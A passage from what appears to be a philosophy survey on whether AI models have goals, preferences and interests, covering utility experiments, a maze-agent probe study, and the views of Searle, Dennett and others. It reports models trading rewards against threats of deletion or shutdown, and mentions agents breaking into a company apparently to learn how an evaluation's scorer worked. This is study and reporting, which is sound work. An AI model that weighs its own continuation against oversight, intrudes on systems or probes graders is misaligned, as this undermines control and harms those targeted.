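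These results conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues used fairly small models, and a model can break their condition without choosing in a circle. *Utility Engineering* also lets the random variation differ between outcomes. Suppose B almost always beats C, and A has a slightly higher average utility than either but varies enormously. A would beat C only a little more than half the time, even though the averages still rank all three in a single order. A circle like the one with the athlete is harder to explain, because no set of averages can produce it.

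### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Even a stable ranking might describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about political policies and about saving the lives of different groups and animals. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

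The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the texts without being told which outcome had been offered.

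| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt that urges effort, against the usual prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. The second shows that this was not because the models were already doing their best or because the judges couldn't recognise better work. The last row suggests that the models did not just ignore the text about the sponsor. But developers train models to avoid helping harmful causes, and this training may affect their writing even if the models don't weigh outcomes.

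The result shows that the fitted utility function is a poor guide to what the models are directed at when they write. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences, since a careful human translator might do equally good work for a charity they love and one they find dull. The museum question in the earlier study also asked for a choice, so its 60 per cent figure shows only that the preferences carry over to another way of choosing.

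Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave models a simple game with outcomes that would affect the models themselves. A model could take 1, 2 or 3 points, and the prompt told it to maximise its points. Taking 3 points carried a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, more human oversight or less computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. In another version, taking 2 points earned the model free time. Eight models played each version 50 times at each level, which gave 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward.

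In 23 combinations, the level had a statistically significant effect on the choice, but the researchers counted only five as coherent trade-offs. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points when there was no threat of deletion and gave them up at every level above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the risk of deletion reached 50 per cent. In 26 combinations, the researchers found no trade-off at all.

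The absence of a trade-off is poor evidence for Mikaelson and colleagues' inference that current models lack unified preferences. A model that always takes 3 points, whatever the threat, is perfectly consistent and does what the prompt asked. They also set a strict standard for coherence, requiring the share of 3-point choices to change in the same direction at every step. GPT-4o's response to restrictions on its abilities varied by 90 percentage points between levels, but they counted it as weak because the change was uneven. With 50 answers at each level, chance can easily move the share by 6 percentage points, enough to reverse a small step. The five clear cases are good evidence that some models respond to the size of some threats, but the experiment cannot establish how many of the others have stable preferences.

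### Using ability towards a given goal

Another question is how fully a language model pursues a goal it has been given. A low score on a task doesn't answer this, because the model may be using all the ability it has and still fail. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal.

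Some researchers measure how goal-directed a language model is by breaking a task into smaller ones, testing the model on each, and estimating how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those skills. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. From separate tests of how well it measures and stacks blocks, the researchers might calculate that it could build a tower of 100 centimetres. If it measures only a few blocks and builds a tower of 80 centimetres, it has fallen short of its ability. A less capable model that could build only a 60-centimetre tower, and builds one that tall, counts as fully goal-directed.

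Everitt and colleagues tested language models on gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Their method separates a model's ability from its pursuit of a goal better than the measure by MacDermott and colleagues does, but not completely, because combining several skills in a long task is itself a skill. For example, a model might stop measuring blocks because it has lost track of which ones it has measured, and separate tests of each skill would not reveal that weakness.

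The measure also covers only the goal given in the prompt, so it cannot detect a goal the model already has. A low score could mean that the model pursues no goal very strongly, or that it pursues a different one, such as giving a short answer.

### Looking inside a language model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of GPT-OSS 20B's behaviour with probes of its internal numbers. They gave the model a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It could write out its reasoning before each move.

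The agent made the best possible move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. The agent was therefore not just favouring certain directions, as the CoinRun agent favoured going right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the agent took that route 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training texts that keys help players win games, and that this association, stored in its weights,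 competes with the goal in the prompt.

The researchers looked for a representation of the maze by training probes to predict what was on each square from the model's internal numbers. The best probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. The researchers then compared the agent's mistakes with this decoded map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map.

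This could mean that the agent was pursuing the goal sensibly but with a false picture of the maze, like the salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream. But some of the matches must be luck, because the agent has only four possible moves and two are often equally good. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one, about 87 per cent against 82. The decoded map is therefore at best a rough version of whatever guided the agent.

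Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for plans. From the model's internal states just before its reasoning began, the best probe predicted the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. After the reasoning, the same kind of probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, up from 42, but predicted long sequences less well. The map also became harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the internal states from representing the layout of the maze to representing the choice of the next move. Some of the plan may also be in the reasoning the model has written out, where a probe of the last few internal states would miss it. That would be a reason to count the conversation, as well as the network, as part of what has the plan.

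The evidence that the model uses these representations is weaker than it is for the Sokoban network. Changing the model's internal states at a single layer, in the places where the probes had found the map, did not change its moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either where the model processed the maze or just before it answered. Shea's account requires the model to use what it represents, but the probes show only that the model holds information about the goal square. Because the prompt contained that information, the model would probably hold some of it even if it were not pursuing the goal.

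### How the positions read the evidence

In *Understanding artificial agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that agency has several dimensions, so we shouldn't look for a single line between agents and everything else. He distinguishes how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans and whether it acts for reasons. A chatbot that only answers questions may plan a long essay but have little direct effect on the world. The same model can affect the world more directly when a program lets it send emails and run code.

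Dung's account fits the mixed results well. The maze agent was strongly directed at the goal square, and it probably planned only a few moves ahead. The account also explains why developers can change a system's agency without retraining the model. But such a profile does not show which goal a system has, and researchers still have to decide whether they are profiling a conversation or the model's weights.

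In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether the models have inner representations and whether the models have stable dispositions to act on them. They think the models do have inner representations, according to most philosophical theories of representation. Some of the best evidence comes from a small network that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a record of the board in its internal numbers, and when they altered that record, the network's predictions changed to match.

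Goldstein and Levinstein regarded the second question as open, and later experiments bear on it. Models choose some outcomes over others fairly consistently across separate conversations, but Zhou and Ackerman found that these dispositions did not affect how well the models wrote. Within a task, the maze agent kept heading for its assigned goal when the researchers rotated the maze or put a locked door in the way. The case for a goal is therefore stronger for a model working under instructions than for the weights alone. People also adopt goals that others give them, and an employee who works hard at an assigned task has the goal of finishing it. The result will still disappoint anyone who thinks that real desires must come from within.

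Sceptics think that much of the talk about language models' goals reflects the observer. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare it to the way users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, credited it with understanding because of a few verbal cues. Modern models are far more fluent, which makes the impression stronger but not necessarily more accurate. Freire and colleagues accept that it can be useful to describe a model as if it had goals. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, while people set its objectives and limits. Such a system need not have humanlike intentions or motives.

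This is a good description of the maze agent, whose goal came from the prompt. The agent's pull towards useless keys doesn't seriously challenge the description, because tools can have quirks, just as a clock can run fast without having the goal of running fast. It is less clear how a sceptic should interpret long, flexible behaviour that nobody asked for. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked. A sceptic can treat this motive as another "as if" description, but if it predicts what such agents will try next, Dennett would be willing to call it a goal. Freire and colleagues mostly deny that these systems have human mental lives, and their definition of an agentic tool allows a system to pursue a goal without one.

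## Whether a goal requires consciousness

In the philosopher John Searle's view, only something that is conscious at least some of the time can really want or aim at anything. He would have said that a tool with no mental life, such as a thermostat, has goals only "as if", or in a manner of speaking.

His argument concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. A desire for water is about water, and a represented goal is about the state it represents. If only conscious creatures can have states that are about something, the representational account of goals applies only to them. A thermostat or a bacterium could still have a goal in the sense of returning to a set point, because that doesn't require it to have states that are about something.

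### Searle's argument

Searle distinguished a person's thirst from the meaning of a sentence about thirst and from the "thirst" of a lawn. A thirsty person's desire is about water whatever anybody else thinks, so its intentionality is original, or intrinsic. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a gardener calls a lawn thirsty, nothing in the lawn is about water. Murphy (2014) quotes Searle's examples of similar talk about machines, such as that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that a carburettor knows when to enrich the fuel mixture.

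In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) argued that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. He called this the connection principle. His argument starts from the premise that a state with original intentionality always presents its object in a particular way, which he called its aspectual shape. For example, somebody who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, even though water is H₂O.

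The next premise is that behaviour and brain activity do not determine a desire's aspect. A person who wants water and a person who wants H₂O may both go to the tap. Searle thought that even a complete description of their neurons would not show who wanted which, because an observer would still have to infer which aspect went with which pattern of activity. When a desire is conscious, the experience of wanting determines its aspect. But while a desire is unconscious, nothing exists in the person except neurons and their activity. Searle concluded that an unconscious desire has an aspect only because those neurons could produce a conscious desire with that aspect.

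Under the principle, a sleeping student can want to pass an exam, because she could want it consciously when she wakes. But the principle excludes many states that psychologists and linguists use in their explanations. In many English accents, for example, speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". If somebody invents a verb, "to bling", these speakers will call a person who does it a "blinger", without the hard "g". A linguist may explain this by saying that they unconsciously follow a rule about words formed from verbs. If no speaker could ever become conscious of following it, Searle would deny that the rule is in their minds.

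He proposed replacing such explanations with a description of the neurons that produce the behaviour and an account of what the behaviour does for the organism. He compared this with Darwin's effect on biology. People once said that a plant turned towards the sun because it was seeking light. Modern biologists say that hormones make one side of the stem grow faster, and that plants that turned towards the sun survived better.

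### Objections to the connection principle

Fodor and Lepore reply in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle has not found a version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. One version is that a creature that can never be conscious cannot have states that are about anything. They find this plausible, but it does not conflict with psychology, because the people psychologists study are conscious. Another version is that the content of an unconscious thought must be something that somebody could think consciously. Linguists meet that condition whenever they consciously consider a rule they believe speakers follow unconsciously. The principle conflicts with cognitive science only if it says that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious.

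They argue that this last version is implausible. Becoming conscious usually changes what a state does, and what a state does partly determines what kind of state it is. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, but cannot say it until they remember it. The effects before and after remembering differ so much that these may be two states with the same content, just as a whisper and a shout can be two events with the same content.

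This is a good defence of psychology, but it does little to support the view that thermostats or neural networks have goals. The version that Fodor and Lepore find plausible would exclude any system that can never be conscious. They object, however, that Searle gives no positive reason for it. He argues only that he can think of nothing else that would separate real intentionality from the "as if" kind, and they reply that he hasn't explained why the difference shouldn't be humidity or the time of day.

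The phrase "in principle" is also unclear. Searle accepted that a desire could still be mental if damage prevented it from becoming conscious, since the same brain state would be a conscious desire in a healthy person. But suppose some people were conscious of following the rule about "singer" and "finger", and had the same brain state as everyone else who follows it. By Searle's reasoning, the rest of us would then have a blockage too, and our rule would count as mental after all.

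Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle's premises are incompatible with unconscious mental causes, such as an unconscious desire for revenge that makes a man forget a friend's birthday. If the desire has no aspect while it is unconscious, then nothing in the man at that moment presents the friend as someone to punish. His neurons make him forget, and their ability to produce a conscious wish for revenge on some other occasion does not contribute. González Castán, in *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*, also concludes that Searle's theory gives no coherent picture of unconscious mental states. Searle could accept that only the neurons cause the forgetting, but then the wish for revenge would explain it no better than the linguist's rule explains the pronunciation.

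Many philosophers think that a state's function can fix its aspect, so they reject the premise that only consciousness can. Suppose a delivery robot has one record for the customer at 12 Elm Street and another for the person who ordered a piano. They are the same person, but nothing in the robot's memory connects the two records. If somebody tells the robot that the customer at 12 Elm Street has moved, it will take that customer's letters to the new address and the piano to the old one. An engineer can discover from the robot's memory that it represents one person in two ways, without asking whether it has experiences.

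Searle could answer that the records are about a customer only because engineers set them up that way. The example needs a separate account of how inner states come to be about things. Shea's is one such account, and it allows evolution or learning to give a state its task. But the example does show that a difference in aspect can be a difference in function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), the philosopher Robert Van Gulick argued that Searle's notion of aspect already contains the idea of consciousness, and that Searle's conclusion does not follow from a more neutral notion.

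*Consciousness and the first person* (2007) finds a related assumption in Searle's argument, that having a subjective perspective implies being conscious. The desert ant is a useful test of this assumption because its record gives the nest's distance and direction from the ant itself, and so represents the nest from a particular point of view. The experiments with stilts are good evidence that the ant uses this record, and researchers could gather that evidence without first establishing whether ants are conscious.

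### Aboutness that comes from experience

Other philosophers have developed a general theory, called the phenomenal intentionality theory, that all intentionality either consists in experience or derives from it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended it in 2002, starting with the experience of seeing a red pen on a table. The experience presents the red as belonging to an object in a certain place, and they think nobody could have exactly this experience without it seeming to them that something red was there.

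Horgan and Tienson say much the same about thoughts and desires. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" may mean that going to see relatives can be boring or that relatives who visit can be boring. They claim that a reader who switches between these meanings will notice a change in experience, although the words stay the same.

If they are right, experience could settle what a thought or desire is about when behaviour and brain activity leave that open. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of joined rabbit parts, so it is hard to say what in the brain makes a thought be about the rabbit rather than the parts. Supporters of the theory answer that the two thoughts feel different. Wanting cheese might likewise feel different from wanting to stop being hungry, even if both desires led a mouse along the same path.

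This answer requires each thought to have its own distinctive feel, and people disagree about whether their thoughts do. The philosopher Robert Wilson tested this on himself. He thought that George Bush was president while imagining a televised speech, then took a break and had the same thought without any distinctive experience. The argument also implies that if all the physical facts leave a thought's content open but experience settles it, then experience is something beyond the physical facts. Anyone who believes that experience is physical therefore has to reject part of the argument.

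Supporters also disagree about unconscious states. Angela Mendelovici holds that only experiences are really about anything, so the sleeping student's wish to pass her exam is at most a tendency to have certain experiences. Horgan and Tienson think that some unconscious states are about things because of how they connect with experiences. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state is about whatever a perfectly rational and well-informed interpreter would take it to be about. His view might allow a thermostat to have a goal, which brings it close to Dennett's intentional stance. Unlike Dennett, Kriegel holds that the interpreter's own thoughts get their content from experience rather than from another interpreter.

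A case from Christopher Peacocke challenges the idea that unconscious attitudes are only tendencies to have conscious ones. Someone may sincerely deny being sexist and have only non-sexist conscious thoughts, but behave in plainly sexist ways. It is natural to say that this person has sexist beliefs, and an observer might similarly say they have the goal of keeping women out of senior jobs. The person's behaviour supports both claims even though their conscious thoughts count against them.

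The dispute with cognitive science may be smaller than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mendelovici and some other supporters emphasise what they share with their opponents. Both sides agree that unconscious states have functions and correspond to things in the world, and that treating them as representations is often useful. On this view, all the results of the Sokoban network experiments still stand. The network has states that work like plans, but they are not about boxes in the way that a conscious player's thoughts are.

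### Dennett against original intentionality

Dennett denied that any intentionality is original rather than derived. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined someone who wants to survive until the 25th century by being frozen in a capsule. The best plan is to house the capsule in a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots. The builder cannot foresee every situation, so the robot has to make its own plans and may come to pursue ends the builder would not have chosen.

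On the traditional view, the robot's goals are still derived from its builder's. Dennett replied that human goals would then be derived too. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines that natural selection built for their genes. If the robot's goals are merely derived because something else's survival explains its design, the same is true of ours. But human goals are as real as any, so being derived does not make a goal unreal.

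Searle could point out that the robot's goals might derive from its builder's desires, whereas natural selection has no desires. But this means a process without a mind can produce creatures with real goals, and it is hard to see why a process that includes an engineer could not. Searle can still say that people have experiences and the robot doesn't. That may be the important difference, but the robot's origin is not evidence for it.

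### Unconscious goals in people

Psychologists have tried to show experimentally that people can pursue goals without being aware of them. In *The Automated Will* (2001), John Bargh and colleagues gave students a word-search puzzle. Some students looked for words that included "win", "strive" and "achieve", while the others looked for neutral words such as "carpet". On later puzzles, the students who had seen the achievement words found 26 words on average and the others found 21.5. In another experiment, a hidden camera filmed participants as they heard an instruction over an intercom to stop working. Of those who had seen achievement words, 57 per cent carried on, compared with 22 per cent of the rest.

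Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts proposed that a word can activate a person's representation of an outcome without the person noticing, and that the person will work for that outcome if they associate it with something pleasant. In 2008, Aarts, Custers and Hans Marien asked students to squeeze a handgrip after words about exertion had flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The words made the students start squeezing sooner, but the students put in extra effort only if pleasant words, such as "good", had appeared with them. In *The Unconscious Will* (2010), Custers and Aarts concluded from this and similar work that people can pursue goals without being aware of them.

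Later experiments have cast doubt on the word-search result. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 98 participants and found no benefit from achievement words. They again found none with 66 participants and a five-minute delay, which Bargh and colleagues had found to strengthen the effect. A larger project in 2018 tested a related claim, that thinking about professors makes people do better at general-knowledge questions than thinking about football hooligans. The original study had reported a 13 per cent advantage. The 2018 project found a difference of 0.14 per cent across 23 laboratories and 4,493 participants.

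A 2016 review by Evan Weingarten and colleagues was more favourable. It combined 352 results from 133 studies of how words influence behaviour and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when the words concerned something that participants valued, as Custers and Aarts would predict. Weingarten and colleagues thought that unpublished failures had inflated the average only slightly. But the average would still be too high if researchers in the original studies tried several analyses and reported the most favourable. Direct replications deserve more weight, so it is doubtful that a few words can reliably give people a goal.

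Even if Bargh's results always replicated, they would not show that a system that is never conscious can have goals. His participants were awake, knew that they were doing puzzles, and could have become aware of wanting to do well. The connection principle allows unconscious goals that a person could become aware of. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality could add that the goal got its content from the participants' earlier experiences of success.

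States that never become conscious would be a better test. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues studied a woman, D.F., who, after brain damage, could not say how a slot was tilted or show its angle by turning a card in her hand. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle as she reached. Something in her brain evidently represented the tilt, in Shea's sense, and guided her hand. Searle would call it a neural mechanism with a useful function. Both descriptions predict the same movements, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

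### Language models and derived intentionality

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies Searle's distinction to language models. In his example, a thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought means something to that person. Keshet argues that the outputs of language models are like the thermometer's reading.

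Keshet argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they produce. A model's training rewards it for predicting the next word or word fragment, not for saying what is true. It learns how words relate to other words, without a body or senses to connect them with things, and he thinks models that also process images still depend mostly on text. When a model answers, a program draws each word from a set of probabilities, which he says is not choosing. A model may also say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as its own commitment.

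That conclusion could be true even if the models have goals, since a dog can have goals without being morally responsible. Keshet's reasons are less convincing as an argument against goals. The reward used in training does not determine what a network will represent. For example, the network that learned only to predict Othello moves came to use an inner record of the board. Keshet also says that sampling is not used in training. This is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has sampled itself. On Dretske's account, a system gains reasons of its own by learning from the results of its own actions.

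Keshet also considers functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. He objects that producing the same outputs as a mind from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists could agree, because they think that having a mind also depends on what happens between input and output. They can say that Block's machine, which looks up its replies in an enormous list, has the wrong inner organisation to have a mind.

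The objection about connecting words with things is harder to answer. Freire and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who applies Millikan's theory of functions to language. On this theory, words have functions that depend on how they correspond to the world. If a model produces words using inner states that correspond to the world in the right way, its sentences may be about things in their own right. But Freire and colleagues point out that this would be a fact about the model's words and would not show that the model believes or wants anything.

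Keshet requires a state to be "meaningful for the system itself", which could mean two things. If he means that the system must experience the meaning, he needs an argument like Searle's to show that experience is necessary. If he means that the system must use the state because of what it stands for, researchers can test for this. The Sokoban network does well on such tests, but the maze experiments gave only weak evidence that a language model uses states this way.

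### Whether a goal gives a system interests

Even if a system can have a goal without being conscious, that doesn't settle whether anything can be good or bad for it. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every organism has a good of its own. He called organisms teleological centres of life, because all their activities tend towards their own survival, growth and reproduction. A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree, even though the tree feels nothing and doesn't care what happens to it.

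Paul Taylor did not extend this to machines, because people had built their purposes into them. The philosopher John Basl objects that this difference is not enough. If naturally selected functions give a tree a good of its own, then designed functions should give one to a corkscrew, since both can succeed or fail by some standard. It also doesn't seem to matter that the standard came from somebody else's plans, since a bacterium that biologists built to break down spilled oil could flourish or die just as a natural one does. Basl thinks the comparison counts against giving moral weight to the good of organisms that lack consciousness, not in favor of worrying about the welfare of corkscrews.

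A defender of Paul Taylor could appeal to self-maintenance, since a tree, unlike a corkscrew, keeps itself alive. But a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger also does a little to keep itself going, and few people think a flat battery harms it. The male *Antechinus*, which dies from its frantic mating, raises a different problem, because the mating is good for it by the standard of selected function but bad for it by the standard of self-maintenance.

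In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini start from desires instead. On a desire-satisfaction theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to language agents, programs that use a language model to form plans, store memories and act. In a 2023 experiment, Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 such agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited others, and five came. If a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce plans and actions, this agent had a desire to hold a party, and that desire was satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents of this kind may well have wellbeing, and that it is far from obvious that wellbeing requires consciousness.

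The argument depends on a strict account of desire. If a system could satisfy its desires just by getting whatever a fitted utility function scores highly, the twitching robot would have a perfect life, because every history it produces gets the highest possible score. The party-planning agent is a better candidate for having desires, since its aim shaped what it did over many steps.

Satisfying a real desire may not benefit the person who has it. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train, hoping that she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she does recover, this hardly seems to improve the life of the person who hoped for it. One explanation is that a satisfied desire benefits someone only if it affects their experience, which would exclude an unconscious agent. Another is that only desires about one's own life count, in which case the agent might still benefit from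 its party.

Many philosophers hold that only sentient beings, those that can feel pleasure or suffering, can benefit from anything. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a stone has no interests because it cannot suffer, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road. The comparison is persuasive about stones and mice, but it does not test the disputed case of something that plans but cannot suffer, because a stone does not plan.

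David Chalmers separates consciousness from sentience by imagining beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and have goals, such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure, pain or other emotions. It would seem seriously wrong to kill one for convenience, which suggests that a being can have interests without sentience. But because Vulcans are conscious, the example does not show that an unconscious system could have interests.

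In a thought experiment on the other side, an unconscious agent with plans and desires is given a single experience, of an unchanging white field, and is otherwise left the same. If success in its plans was not good for the agent before, it is hard to see how this experience could make it good. Someone who thinks feelings are what matter can reply that the experience makes no difference, because it feels neither good nor bad. But that person then has to explain why it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan, a being that is conscious but has no good or bad feelings.
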